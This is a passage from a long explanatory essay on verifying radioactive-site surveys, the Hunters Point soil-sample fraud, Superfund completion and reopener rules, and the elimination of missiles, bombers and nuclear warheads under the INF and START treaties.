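Scanning is cheaper than sampling. A surveyor moves a detector slowly over the ground or floor between the sampling points, covering all of a Class 1 unit and usually less of the others. A scan is less sensitive than a laboratory test because the detector spends little time over each spot. In the NRC's example, the laboratory can detect 20 becquerels of cobalt-60 per kilogram of soil, while the scanner can detect only 185 or more, which is above the DCGL of 140. If the whole lawn contained 150 becquerels per kilogram, the scan would probably miss it, but the samples would probably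 detect it.

MARSSIM allows a higher limit for small patches, because a patch the size of a doormat gives a family less dose than a whole garden at the same concentration. This limit is the DCGL multiplied by an "area factor", so with a DCGL of 140 and an area factor of 5, the limit for the patch is 700. Surveyors compare each high reading with this limit, a step known as the elevated measurement comparison, and investigate any that exceed it.

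This comparison also determines whether the grid is fine enough. If the scanner could not detect less than 1,000 becquerels per kilogram, it might miss a patch that exceeded its limit of 700. The planner would then have to move the sampling points closer together until any patch that fit between them was small enough to have a limit of at least 1,000. In the workshop, the less sensitive scanner can detect as little as 6,000 becquerels per square metre and the DCGL is 8,300, so the planners needed no extra points.

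A patch below its own limit still adds to the dose from the rest of the unit. Revision 1 handles this with a sum, where δ is the average concentration in the unit, C is the average in the patch and F is the area factor:

δ / DCGL + (C − δ) / (F × DCGL) < 1

If δ is 56, C is 400 and F is 5, the sum is 0.40 + 0.49 = 0.89 and the unit passes. If C is 500, the sum is 1.03 and the unit fails, even though both concentrations are below their separate limits.

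Scanning only works for radiation that reaches the detector. Strontium-90 gives off beta particles, which a thin layer of soil stops, so a surveyor walking over buried strontium with a gamma detector will find nothing. For strontium in soil, the survey depends almost entirely on the samples.

### Clean soil in the sample bags at Hunters Point

The error rates in these tests hold only if every sample came from the place on its label. At Hunters Point, a former naval shipyard of about 500 acres in San Francisco, some samples came from other places.

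The Navy decontaminated ships at Hunters Point Shipyard after nuclear weapons tests, and the yard joined the Superfund list of heavily polluted sites in 1989. Tetra Tech EC, an engineering contractor, worked on the radioactive contamination from 2003 to 2014, according to SFist's *Judge Says Federal Law Protects Navy Contractor In Botched Hunters Point Shipyard* (2026). The Navy paid the company both to clean the site and to test its own cleanup.

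Two Tetra Tech supervisors, Stephen Rolfe and Justin Hubbard, admitted replacing contaminated soil samples with clean soil and falsifying records so that contaminated areas would appear to pass. A judge sentenced each to eight months in prison in 2018. Seven former workers had sued the company in 2013, and Mission Local (2026) reports that they alleged the company told them to make such swaps. *Tetra Tech to pay $57 million over falsifying soil test results* (Peoples Gazette, 2026) reports that the government joined the litigation and also alleged that the company had manipulated its database so that scans from one place appeared to come from another.

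Tetra Tech disputed how far the fraud went. According to ENR's *Tetra Tech-U.S. Cleanup Dispute in San Francisco Grows*, the company said that the claims came mainly from samples that two former employees had falsified in 2012, and that it had already dealt with the problem with the Navy. In August 2026 it settled the government's claims for $57 million, of which nearly $12 million goes to the seven workers. The guilty pleas are firm evidence that two supervisors swapped samples, but the evidence for a wider fraud comes mostly from the workers and the agencies' reviews of the data.

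The Navy first noticed irregular soil samples in 2012, SFist reports, although Mission Local dates the discovery to 2013. The problem looked contained at first. In a statement about its investigation, the NRC said the Navy had identified the falsified records before anyone released the buildings or land, and that Tetra Tech had resampled the suspect areas. The commission proposed a $7,000 penalty.

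The Navy re-examined the contractor's data and found a much larger problem. In September 2017 it concluded that 15% of the soil samples from Parcel B and 49% of those from Parcel G needed retesting, according to SFBay's *Company accused of faking Hunters Point cleanup agrees to pay for retesting*. The EPA examined the Navy's report on two parcels and recommended resampling 90%, according to ENR's *Radioactive Soil Scandal Continues at Former San Francisco Naval Shipyard*. In March 2018 an EPA official named four more suspect parcels in a letter that PEER, a campaign group of public employees, obtained and published.

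The gap between 49% and 90% may exist partly because the agencies were looking for different problems. Fraud is hard to prove from old data. In CBS News' *San Francisco Hunters Point Superfund Site To Be Retested After Report*, a Navy official said that the data had inconsistencies "indicative of falsification", but that natural differences between soils might explain some of them. FoundSF's *Dirty Deeds Done Dirt Cheap at Hunters Point* quotes a letter in which the EPA raised other faults too, including inadequate scans and a poor chain of custody. The EPA's approach suits the survey better. If a site counts as contaminated until the owner proves otherwise, the owner can't rely on a sample merely because nobody has proved it fake.

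A larger sample would not have prevented this. Suppose the soil in a unit contains 300 becquerels per kilogram, against a DCGL of 140, and a worker fills all 15 bags from a clean patch nearby. All 15 samples pass, and the calculated risk of a wrongful release is still at most 5%. If the plan had called for 29 samples, the worker would have filled 29 bags from the same patch. The fakes may also weaken the next survey. Soil from a single patch tends to vary less than soil from a whole unit, so a planner who estimates σ from the fakes will conclude that the next unit needs fewer samples.

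Ordinary custody rules don't solve the problem either. In the NRC's factory example, the surveyors label each soil sample with its location, date and time, seal it in a bag, weigh it and send it to an independent laboratory. These steps protect the sample once it is in the bag, but they don't prove where the soil came from. If someone bagged clean soil from elsewhere, the laboratory would measure it accurately and report the result under the wrong location. To catch a swap, someone who doesn't work for the contractor has to watch the digging or later take new samples from the same points.

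### The resurvey

Greenaction, an environmental group suing the Navy and the EPA, says in its *Second Amended Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025) that the Navy agreed in 2018 to discard Tetra Tech's data. ENR had reported that the Navy would retest all of the contractor's soil samples from the two parcels. Greenaction says the plan the agencies adopted for Parcel G in 2019 instead required the Navy to retest a third of the contractor's soil work first, and the rest if it found any contamination.

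The chance of finding contamination depends on how many areas are contaminated. Suppose the contractor worked on 60 areas, and the Navy retests 20 of them at random, then the other 40 if it finds contamination. If ten of the 60 are contaminated, the Navy has about a 99% chance of picking at least one of them. If three are contaminated, the chance is 71%, and if only one is, it is 33%. Retesting the remaining areas after a find makes the plan much stronger than a one-off sample of a third, provided the Navy follows through.

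Greenaction's complaint alleges that retesting found contamination in Parcel G in 2021, including strontium-90, but that the Navy didn't go on to retest everything. At a hearing in 2026, a government lawyer replied that hauling all the soil would be very expensive, and that the Navy, with the regulators' agreement, wanted to find out whether the site was safe before paying for that (Courthouse News, 2026). The judge pressed the government on why retesting had taken so long.

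Measuring before digging up a whole shipyard is reasonable. But if the agencies did agree that any contamination would trigger a full retest, they knew the cost when they agreed, so it is a weak reason to reconsider after contamination has been found.

Residents have questioned the new data too. *LOCKED DOORS, OPEN QUESTIONS* (Washington, 2026) describes a community meeting in June 2026 where they asked officials about a disputed plutonium detection and hundreds of soil samples under review. The article is local opinion reporting and doesn't establish that anything was wrong with those samples. Mission Local reports that the cleanup may take another decade.

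More than 300 homeowners already live on Parcel A, which the Navy handed over in 2004. They sued Tetra Tech over the fall in their property values. In August 2026 a judge ruled that a federal law on nuclear accidents allows claims against the company for bodily injury from radiation, but not for economic losses.

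## Closing a cleanup and reopening it

Even a survey done honestly can miss contamination, so people who live near a former industrial site want further cleanup to remain possible, but the company that paid for the first cleanup wants to know that it won't have to pay for more.

The main American law on this is the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act of 1980, known as CERCLA or Superfund. Under it, the EPA can clean up a polluted site itself or make the responsible companies do it. The agency puts the worst sites, including Hunters Point, on its National Priorities List.

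### What "complete" means

Suppose a factory has leaked solvent into the soil and groundwater. Its owner agrees, in a court-approved settlement called a consent decree, to dig out the soil and build a plant to pump up and treat the groundwater. After two years the soil is gone and the plant is running. Under EPA's *Close Out Procedures for National Priorities List Sites* (2022), the agency can record both projects as completed "remedial actions". It can also declare "construction completion" for the whole site, although the groundwater may stay undrinkable for another 30 years.

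The EPA introduced the label "construction completion" in the early 1990s because outsiders were judging the programme by how many sites it had taken off the list, which ignored years of building work. The label has "no legal or financial significance", and the EPA can apply it before anyone has restricted land use. It is a reasonable way to track progress, but a house buyer who hears that a cleanup is "complete" could easily misunderstand the label.

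The consent decree uses almost the same words, "certification of completion of the remedial action", for something much stricter. The owner normally has to report that it has done all the work and met the decree's standards, and the EPA has to agree. In this example, that would take until the groundwater is clean.

| Statement | What it promises | Who signs or approves it |
|---|---|---|
| Remedial action completion | One project is finished or, for groundwater, its equipment works | A regional EPA official |
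| Construction completion | Everything the cleanup needs has been built | The EPA's regional Superfund director, with headquarters' agreement |
| Certification under the decree | The company has done the work and met the standards | The EPA |
| Site completion | The whole site meets its cleanup levels, and the EPA expects no more Superfund work | The EPA's regional administrator |
| Deletion from the list | No further Superfund work is appropriate | EPA headquarters, with the state's agreement |
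| Covenant not to sue | The government will not sue the company again over this contamination, with exceptions | The EPA and the Attorney General, then a court |

Before deleting a site, the EPA also gives the public 30 days to comment. A deleted site can still be contaminated. According to NGWA's *EPA finalizes deletion of six full sites and two partial sites* (2026), the EPA deleted six whole sites and parts of two others in August 2026, and proposed deleting parts of three more. Ten sites still had long-term groundwater monitoring and restrictions on groundwater use. The EPA can also delete a site before the cleanup is finished if a separate hazardous-waste programme has taken over and is making adequate progress.

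Deletion is also easy to reverse. The EPA can do more work at a deleted site without relisting it, and after a significant release of pollution it can put the site back on the list without scoring the hazard again.

Where contamination stays, the EPA relies partly on land-use controls, such as banning wells or vegetable gardens, or requiring a permit to dig. The agency requires these controls to be in place before site completion, and federal rules normally forbid using them as a substitute for cleaning up. The controls work only if future owners know about them and somebody still enforces them decades later.

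### Releasing the company from liability

The company needs a covenant not to sue, under section 122(f) of the law (section 9622 in the U.S. Code), to be protected from another lawsuit. None of the EPA's internal milestones gives it that protection. The government can offer a covenant if doing so is in the public interest and would speed up the cleanup, and if the company is obeying its decree. The covenant covers future liability only once the EPA has certified that the remedial action is complete, and the company can lose it by breaking the agreement.

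Most covenants must also contain a reopener, which EPA (1987) defined as a provision that reserves the agency's right to require more work despite the covenant. The law requires it to cover conditions unknown when the EPA certified completion. If builders find leaking drums under the factory's car park ten years later, and nobody knew about them at certification, the government can sue the company again.

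The law also lets the government add other exceptions it considers necessary to protect public health. The EPA's standard decrees use this power to add a second reopener for new information showing that the cleanup doesn't protect people. This matters when people knew a chemical was in the ground but not how harmful it was.

A company can sometimes avoid the unknown-conditions reopener. The law waives it for waste that the company treats so thoroughly that neither the waste nor any by-product poses a significant foreseeable risk, and for waste that the company sends to a secure site elsewhere because the government rejected an acceptable plan that didn't involve moving it. Companies responsible for only a small share of the pollution can also settle without this reopener. In "extraordinary circumstances", the government can leave it out of any settlement if the other terms give enough assurance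 that the public will be safe.

A reopener mostly determines who pays. If the government has given up its right to sue, it can still clean up the drums, but it may have to use public money.

### Five-year reviews

A right to reopen a case is of little use unless someone checks the site, so Section 121(c) requires a review at least every five years if the cleanup leaves hazardous substances behind. The EPA applies this requirement where the remaining contamination is too high for people to use the land without restrictions. It keeps reviewing these sites after deleting them from the list, and it can delete a site before its first review.

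Reviewers ask whether the remedy is working as planned and whether the original assumptions about exposure still hold, according to slides titled *Federal Facility Five-Year Reviews* (2020). They also consider whether the science on the chemicals has changed and whether any other relevant information has come to light. In the factory example, they might find that the treatment plant still works as planned but that a nursery school has been built next door.

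They can reach five conclusions:

- "Protective" means that the remedy protects people and the environment.
- "Short-term protective" means that it does so for now but needs more work to last. For example, nobody may be drinking the groundwater today, but no rule stops a future owner from drilling a well.
- "Will be protective" usually applies to a remedy that is still under construction.
- "Protectiveness deferred" means that the reviewers need more information before they can decide.
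- "Not protective" means that the remedy is failing to protect people or the environment.

EPA's *FY 2024 Superfund Five-Year Review Report to Congress* (2025) gives the latest of the counts below, which are for fiscal years.

| Finding | 2020 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protective | 95 | 84 | 64 | 54 |
| Short-term protective | 134 | 128 | 143 | 140 |
| Will be protective | 21 | 26 | 15 | 15 |
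| Protectiveness deferred | 34 | 20 | 30 | 42 |
| Not protective | 9 | 5 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 293 | 263 | 256 | 261 |

The EPA rated 32% of the sites it reviewed in 2020 as protective, 32% in 2022, 25% in 2023 and 21% in 2024. The decline doesn't prove that sites are getting worse, because most are reviewed only once every five years and each year's batch is different. But in all four years, most of the reviewed sites didn't get a plain "protective" rating, even after years of work. Love Canal, the Niagara Falls neighbourhood whose buried chemical waste helped bring about the Superfund law, was rated protective in 2024.

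The EPA finishes most reviews on time. It completed 257 of the 258 that were due in 2024. It also completed one for the Lake Calumet Cluster in Illinois that had been due in 2012.

Reviewers deferred their conclusions more often at sites that belong to the federal government. In 2024, they did so in 20 of the 40 reviews of federal sites, compared with 22 of the 221 reviews of other sites. The agency that owns a federal site writes the review, although the EPA makes the final decision on protectiveness. The Navy would therefore write the review of its own cleanup at Hunters Point.

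Outsiders may also struggle to check the reviewers' reasoning. The EPA tells Congress that anyone can read all the reviews online, but the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Accessing Superfund Five-Year Reviews Listed in the EPA's Annual Reports to Congress* raises concerns about access to more than half of the federal reviews.

### The higher bar for nuclear sites

The NRC makes it much harder to reopen a site that it has released. Under the current text of section 20.1401(c) of its rules, the commission will require more cleanup only if new information leads it to conclude that the site did not meet the release criteria, and if the remaining radioactivity could pose a "significant threat to public health and safety".

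Suppose the commission releases a site for housing after a survey puts the dose at 20 millirem a year, under the limit of 25. Later someone finds a contaminated patch that brings the true dose to 30. The site didn't meet the criteria, but 5 millirem over the limit is probably not a significant threat, so the case would probably stay closed. A patch that brought the dose to 2,000 millirem would be a much stronger reason to reopen it. The rule doesn't set a numerical threshold for "significant", so the commission has to judge the cases in between.

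Suppose the survey was right, but new research shows that 20 millirem does far more harm than previously thought. The site still meets the criteria under which the commission released it, so the commission would not reopen the case because of the research alone. Under Superfund, such research could be grounds for reopening.

### PFAS and the groundwater that nobody tested

PFAS are a large group of long-lasting synthetic chemicals used in products such as firefighting foam and non-stick coatings. For decades, few people tested for them when cleaning up a site. In April 2024 the EPA designated two of them, PFOA and PFOS, as hazardous substances under Superfund, which gave it more power to make polluters pay for the cleanup. Before the designation, Feltman-Frank (2022) warned that it could lead to new remedies and more work at sites where people believed the cleanup was complete.

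Suppose the factory's groundwater has been free of solvent since 2012 and the EPA has certified the cleanup, but the water also contains 20 parts per trillion of PFOA. In 2016 the EPA advised that drinking water should contain no more than 70 parts per trillion of PFOA and PFOS combined. In 2024 it set a legal limit of 4 parts per trillion for each. The water hasn't changed since 2012, but its PFOA level is now five times the legal limit.

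If nobody knew in 2012 that the PFOA was there, the EPA could use the reopener for unknown conditions. If the factory's records already listed it, the owner could argue that the condition was known and only the danger was new, so the EPA would need the reopener for new information. The EPA might also argue that the covenant never covered PFOA, because the law provides covenants for hazardous substances that the cleanup addressed, and this cleanup addressed only solvent.

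Industry groups challenged the EPA's designation in court, and in September 2025 the agency announced that it would keep the designation. PFAS may explain some of the deferred reviews at federal sites, since many of those sites are military bases where crews trained with firefighting foam, but the totals don't include the reasons for deferral.

### Who should pay for a late discovery

Companies fairly object to reopeners because they can do everything the government asked, pay for it and still get another bill 20 years later when scientists learn something new. If settling never ends the matter, a company may prefer to fight in court from the start, which leaves the pollution in the ground longer. The EPA took this seriously when it revised its standard decree in 1995, in *Superfund Program; Revised Model CERCLA RD/RA Consent Decree*. It wanted to make the terms fairer and get more companies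 to settle.

Buyers worry too, because an owner can be liable for contamination that someone else caused. A developer who can't estimate that risk may build on a clean field outside town and leave the old factory empty.

However, if the company isn't held responsible for contamination discovered late, the burden will fall on taxpayers or the people drinking the water, and they had even less control over what went into the ground.

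Reopeners can also encourage a better initial cleanup. Suppose the owner can cover the waste for $5 million or destroy it for $10 million, and covering it leaves a 20% chance of a further $30 million bill. With a reopener, that risk adds $6 million to the owner's expected cost, so covering the waste costs $11 million on average and destroying it is cheaper. If the government promised never to reopen either cleanup, the owner would save $5 million by covering the waste. The law similarly directs the government to give a more complete covenant in return for a more permanent remedy. The incentive is weaker for a company that expects to be bankrupt before anyone finds the problem.

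The NRC's approach is easier to defend for radiation than it would be for chemicals. Scientists have studied radiation for a long time, and surveyors usually know which radioactive materials a site handled. An industrial site may contain a harmful chemical that no laboratory currently tests for, as was once the case with PFAS.

The law doesn't require five-year reviews at a site where the cleanup left nothing above the limits for unrestricted use, so the sites with the best certificates may be the ones nobody is due to check again. When the EPA designates a new hazardous substance, it could test a sample of those sites for that substance, starting with the ones whose former owners probably used it.

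## Eliminating missiles and bombers under the INF and START treaties

Unlike a former factory, which inspectors can revisit decades later, missiles and bombers can be moved, and a country has good reasons to hide a few. The United States and the Soviet Union still convinced each other that more than 2,000 missiles were gone, mainly by each destroying its missiles in front of the other's inspectors.

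The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. START, signed in 1991, and New START, signed in 2010, only limited the number of longer-range missiles and bombers. The INF Treaty was easier to check in one respect, because after the deadline a single banned missile outside a museum would prove a violation. Under New START, an inspector who saw a missile still had to know whether it took the total over the limit.

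These treaties eliminated delivery vehicles, meaning missiles, their launchers and bombers. A B-52 bomber has a wingspan of 56 metres and needs a long runway, so it is hard to hide from a satellite, and nobody can copy it overnight as they could an encryption key. Each side could declare its vehicles, tag some of them with serial numbers and cut them up in the open. Nuclear warheads are much smaller and their designs are secret, so checking that a country has dismantled one requires different methods.

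The treaties call satellites and a country's other remote monitoring systems "national technical means". Countries could use these to count large objects at known bases, but they needed on-site inspectors to check the details.

### Destroying an SS-20

The destruction of the SS-20, a Soviet missile carried on large trucks, began with a declaration. According to the White House's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message* (1988), a memorandum set up the treaty's database, and separate protocols governed elimination and inspection.

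Inspectors then checked the declaration. The baseline inspections began on 1 July 1988, according to *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan, 1993), the official history of the American inspection agency. Within 60 days, American teams of ten could visit 130 sites in the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia and East Germany, while Soviet teams could visit 31 American sites in the United States and Western Europe. Both sides could visit every listed site, so they didn't have to rely on a sample.

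The Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Elimination of the Missile Systems* (1987), which reproduces the treaty text, sets out the steps for destroying a missile. The Soviet Union first had to notify the United States. Before moving the missile to the elimination site, it could remove the nuclear device and the guidance system. This kept the most secret parts away from foreign inspectors, but it also let the Soviet Union reuse them.

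Just before destruction began, an American inspector recorded the type and number of items. He could also ask to look inside the launch canister, the tube that held the missile, to check that it wasn't empty before it was blown up.

The Soviet crew could then blow up the missile in its canister or burn its stages, the sections that contain the rocket motors. Before a burn, an inspector checked that nobody had attached instruments to collect data, presumably so that the Soviets couldn't use the burn to test the motors. The inspector then had to watch the stages continuously until the fire was out. The crew destroyed any leftover fuel, nozzles and motor cases, and crushed or flattened the front section. A Soviet representative and the American team leader then signed a statement of what the crew had destroyed.

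This is much better evidence than Morgan Stanley had for its hard drives, because the party that needed convincing had itself identified the object, watched its destruction and signed the certificate.

The crew removed the mechanism on the missile's truck that raised the missile, and cut its parts in two, away from any joint where someone could bolt them together again. They also cut at least 0.78 metres off the truck's chassis behind the rear axle.

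The treaty also allowed an owner to destroy missiles by launching them, at least six hours apart. An inspector confirmed the type of missile before each launch, and neither side could collect data from the flight except unencrypted data needed for safety.

The Soviet Union destroyed the last of its 654 SS-20s in May 1991. In all, it eliminated 1,846 missile systems under the INF Treaty and the United States eliminated 846, for a total of 2,692, according to Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*.

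Watching 654 missiles burn can't rule out the existence of ten undeclared ones. But a hidden missile force needs launchers, trained crews and somewhere to practise, all of which satellites or spies might notice. A few missiles in a warehouse would be harder to find, though harder to keep ready for use.

### Watching the factory gates

A country can also destroy its old missiles while building new ones. The INF Treaty therefore let each side keep up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's plants, watching the gates day and night and patrolling the perimeter. American inspectors went to Votkinsk, where the Soviet Union had assembled the SS-20, and Soviet inspectors went to Magna, Utah, where an American plant had made rocket motors for the Pershing II. This continuous portal monitoring could last between three and 13 years.

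The Soviet Union could still assemble the SS-25 at its Votkinsk plant because the missile's intercontinental range put it outside the INF Treaty. The SS-25's first stage looked much like that of the banned SS-20, and missiles left the plant in closed canisters. Inspectors couldn't tell a permitted missile from a banned one just by counting canisters, so the Americans installed X-ray equipment to look inside them.

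Because the plant stayed open, inspectors had to distinguish between two similar products without taking either apart. If it had closed, any missile coming out would have been suspicious. The inspectors also learned nothing about what other factories were making.

Harahan reports early estimates that the American side of the inspection effort, including escorts for Soviet inspectors, would require up to 400 people and more than $120 million a year.

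### Cutting up a B-52

START's *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Conversion or Elimination of the Items*, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, sets out how to destroy a bomber. The owner took the aircraft to a declared facility and, before destroying it, could remove the engines and any equipment that inspectors didn't need to identify it. A crew then cut the aircraft into five large pieces: the tail, the two wings and two sections of fuselage. They cut off the tail at a place that was obviously not a joint, and cut the rest of the fuselage where the wings had been attached.

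A bomber stopped counting towards START's limits as soon as its tail was cut off, but workers had to finish dismantling it within 60 days. The pieces then had to stay visible to satellites for 90 days, unless inspectors confirmed the elimination sooner.

The rules for other items also combined heavy damage with time in the open:

| Item | Required destruction | Time in view afterwards |
|---|---|---|
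| Missile silo | Dig it out to at least 8 metres or blow it up to at least 6 metres | 90 days |
| Shelter for a mobile launcher | Demolish the building and destroy its foundation | 90 days, or until an inspection |
| Bomber | Cut off the tail, separate the wings and cut the fuselage in two | 90 days, or until an inspection |

Under New START, too, delivery vehicles counted toward the total until their owner had converted or eliminated them by the agreed procedures, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020). When the treaty took effect in 2011, 39 old B-52Gs still counted as deployed bombers although they were out of service. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the Air Force planned to remove them from the total by cutting off their tails. As with a former nuclear site, the verifier presumed that the capability remained until the owner proved otherwise.

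A detailed elimination procedure may not cover an unusual object. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis* notes that START initially had no procedure for eliminating a bomber that lacked a tail section, so neither side could eliminate one until a joint commission agreed on how to do it.

### Bombers and launch tubes that can be changed back

START let a country keep a bomber for conventional bombs if it converted the weapons bays and external attachment points so that they could no longer carry nuclear weapons. The country then moved the bomber to a viewing site without flying it, and the other side had 20 days to inspect it.

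The United States used conversion heavily under New START. Scappatura and Tanter (2026), in *After New START*, report that it converted 41 B-52H bombers between 2015 and early 2017. Thirty of these are still in the active fleet, ten are in storage and one crashed. Another 46 active B-52Hs kept their nuclear role.

The physical changes to the bombers were small. According to a description quoted in the Bulgarian newspaper article *САЩ увеличават с 65% основния си флот от бомбардировачи с ядрено оръжие* (Trud), technicians removed a connecting box and the switch that enables nuclear weapons, fitted a plate to block the switch, took out the cable connectors and sealed the wiring.

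The United States also converted four launch tubes on each of its ballistic missile submarines so they could no longer fire Trident missiles. On 5 February 2018, the day New START's limits took effect, Russia notified the United States that it "cannot confirm" that the converted bombers and launch tubes could no longer be used for their original purpose. Scappatura and Tanter think the complaint about bombers concerned electronics in the weapons bays. Inspectors could see that the United States had followed a procedure, but they had no agreed way to test whether the equipment still worked.

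Russia's concern about the bombers looks reasonable given what the Air Force has since disclosed. The Air Force estimated that restoring nuclear capability to some B-52s would cost $4.5 million (Albon, 2024, *Air Force says restoring nukes on some B-52s would cost $4.5 million*). According to Scappatura and Tanter, the estimate covers about 30 aircraft, or about $150,000 each. An official in the B-52 programme called the work "relatively easy", and a former B-52 pilot described the conversions as a hedge against an uncertain future. A law signed in December 2024 authorises the Air Force to reverse the conversions by the end of 2029, but doesn't make the reversal automatic.

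The submarine tubes may be harder to restore. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* says that Congress provided $62 million for conversion work after 1 March 2026, but estimates that the work will take at least several months and possibly years.

Conversion can still be a fair way to enforce a temporary limit, because the change only has to last as long as the treaty, and inspectors who return regularly have some chance of noticing a reversal. This argument for conversion became much weaker after inspections stopped in 2020.

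Destroying a B-52 is more lasting than converting it, partly because the United States stopped building them in the 1960s. A conversion can be reversed with some parts and a few technicians, but replacing a bomber cut into five pieces would require a production line that no longer exists.

### Spare warheads and new missiles

The INF and START elimination procedures did not require anyone to destroy a nuclear warhead. The INF Treaty let a missile's owner remove the nuclear device before inspectors started work, and START required the owner of a mobile missile to remove its reentry vehicles, which carry the warheads, before elimination. Destroying missiles and bombers still reduced the threat, because a warhead is much harder to use against a distant country without them. But stored warheads can be loaded onto the missiles and bombers that remain. The Federation of American Scientists estimates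 that the American and Russian deployed arsenals could nearly double if both countries loaded their existing forces as fully as possible, though it considers this highly unlikely.

New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, but it counted each bomber as carrying only one. According to Scappatura and Tanter, a B-52H can carry 20 nuclear cruise missiles. The 46 nuclear-capable aircraft could therefore carry 920, and restoring nuclear capability to the other 30 would raise this to 1,520. The United States has only about 500 of these missiles assigned to the B-52s, so the supply of missiles is currently a tighter limit than the bombers' capacity.

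Witnessed destruction also couldn't stop a country from making new missiles later. The United States accused Russia of developing and fielding the 9M729, a ground-launched cruise missile with a range that the INF Treaty banned. Russia denied that the missile broke the treaty. INF portal monitoring, which was limited to 13 years, had ended long before, and inspectors outside the Votkinsk plant would have learned little about a cruise missile made at another plant.

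The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019) explains how the treaty ended. President Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would withdraw, citing Russian violations as a key reason. The United States gave formal notice on 2 February 2019, both countries suspended participation, and the treaty lapsed six months later. The signed reports from 1988–1991 were still good evidence that the old missiles were gone, but they didn't cover what Russia had built since.

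### Verification after New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026, but much of its verification had already stopped. Before the pandemic, the two sides conducted 18 inspection visits a year, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) reports that these visits stopped in 2020 and never resumed. When Russia suspended its participation in 2023, it stopped sending data and notifications, and the United States stopped sending its own in response.

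The United States and Russia now monitor each other mostly through national technical means, which can be quite capable. American officials used them to conclude that Russia was probably close to New START's warhead limit for much of 2024 and "may have exceeded" it by a small number. But an inspector allowed to look at a missile might have established how many warheads it carried. The two countries have also lost New START's ban on interfering with each other's satellites and other monitoring systems, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The United States and Russia Can’t Give Up on Arms Control Now* points out.

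*New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Russia has promised to stay within the old limits as long as the United States does. The promise did not restore inspections or data exchanges. In November 2026 the American, Russian and Chinese presidents agreed to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks, but their joint statement set out no steps towards limiting arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

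The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors* proposes an agreement that countries could check by remote sensing alone, building on Cold War treaties that relied largely on satellites. Remote sensing could work well for counting silos and bombers at their bases. It would be much less useful for checking converted B-52s, because a satellite can't see whether someone has reinstalled the switch removed during conversion.

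## Verifying warhead dismantlement without revealing the design

Inspectors could watch crews burn SS-20 missiles, but they can't watch workers dismantle a nuclear warhead because its owner keeps the design secret. They still need to know that a real warhead entered the workshop and that workers took it apart. Otherwise the owner could dismantle a convincing dummy and hide the real warhead.

An honest owner also has reasons for secrecy. Fichtlscherer, Kemp and Brandt (2026) explain in *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* that nuclear-armed states treat information about a warhead's materials as a military secret and fear that sharing it would weaken deterrence. Many people also argue that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids disclosing it.

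The American government studied the problem in the 1960s in a programme called Cloudgap. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads*, a 1969 report concluded that demonstrating warhead destruction in existing plants would reveal many classified details, even with the least intrusive inspection.

### From the missile to the storeroom

Say a country agrees to dismantle a warhead that sits on a missile. A crew removes the warhead, puts it in a container and takes it to a bunker. Later it goes to a dismantlement plant, where workers in a closed room separate the plutonium or uranium from the high explosive. The nuclear components then go into storage. The inspector needs different evidence at each stage:

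| Stage | Main evidence | How the owner could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| On the missile | The inspector chooses the warhead herself | Mount a fake in advance |
| Transport and bunker | Seals and custody records | Swap the warhead before sealing, or defeat the seal |
| Arrival at the plant | A radiation measurement | Build a fake that passes |
| Inside the closed room | Searches before and after, and detectors at the doors | Use a hidden exit or shield the plutonium |
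| Storage of components | Seals and repeated measurements | Remove the components and reuse them |

A seal must be hard to copy as well as hard to open. Yan and Glaser's *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament* describes a tag that Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, used on its measuring equipment. The tag's reflective particles identify the equipment and show whether anyone has tampered with the joint they cover.

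The inspector can't watch the work inside the closed room, so she has to rely on what goes in and out, as American inspectors did at the gates of the Votkinsk missile plant. She searches the room while it is empty, and radiation detectors at the doors guard against anyone secretly carrying plutonium in or out. If one sealed warhead goes in, separate containers of plutonium and explosive come out, and the room is empty again, she has good evidence that the workers took the warhead apart.

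The components need monitoring for as long as they exist because, by the IAEA's estimates of conversion time, a well-equipped state could put their plutonium metal back into a weapon within days.

This custody evidence is useful only if the container held a real warhead when the inspector sealed it. She can't open it, so she needs another test.

### Attributes and templates

One kind of test checks attributes, which are properties that both sides agree a warhead should have. For example, they might agree that it must contain plutonium, that there must be more than 2 kg of it, and that it must be weapons-grade. Researchers have also tried other attributes, such as the plutonium's age, its symmetry and the presence of high explosive.

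The weakness of this approach is that the owner knows exactly what will pass. Glaser, Barak and Goldston made this criticism in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, a 2012 conference paper. Suppose each warhead contains 4 kg of plutonium, which the United States has said could hypothetically be enough for a nuclear device. The owner could take 1.9 kg from each of 100 warheads, and all of them would still pass a test for at least 2 kg. The missing 190 kg would be enough for another 47 warheads.

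Raising the threshold to 3.9 kg would detect this, but it would also reveal almost exactly how much plutonium the warhead contains. The owner could also pass the test with a lump of plutonium that was never part of a warhead, although it would have to give up over 2 kg of weapons-grade material each time.

A template test compares the warhead's radiation with that of a reference warhead, so no one has to agree on what the readings should be. This comparison makes the test much harder to fake. Yan and Glaser report that one American system, tested blind, correctly distinguished 16 types of weapons and components. A template can also reveal that the owner has substituted an old, less useful type of warhead for a modern one, which a short list of attributes would probably miss.

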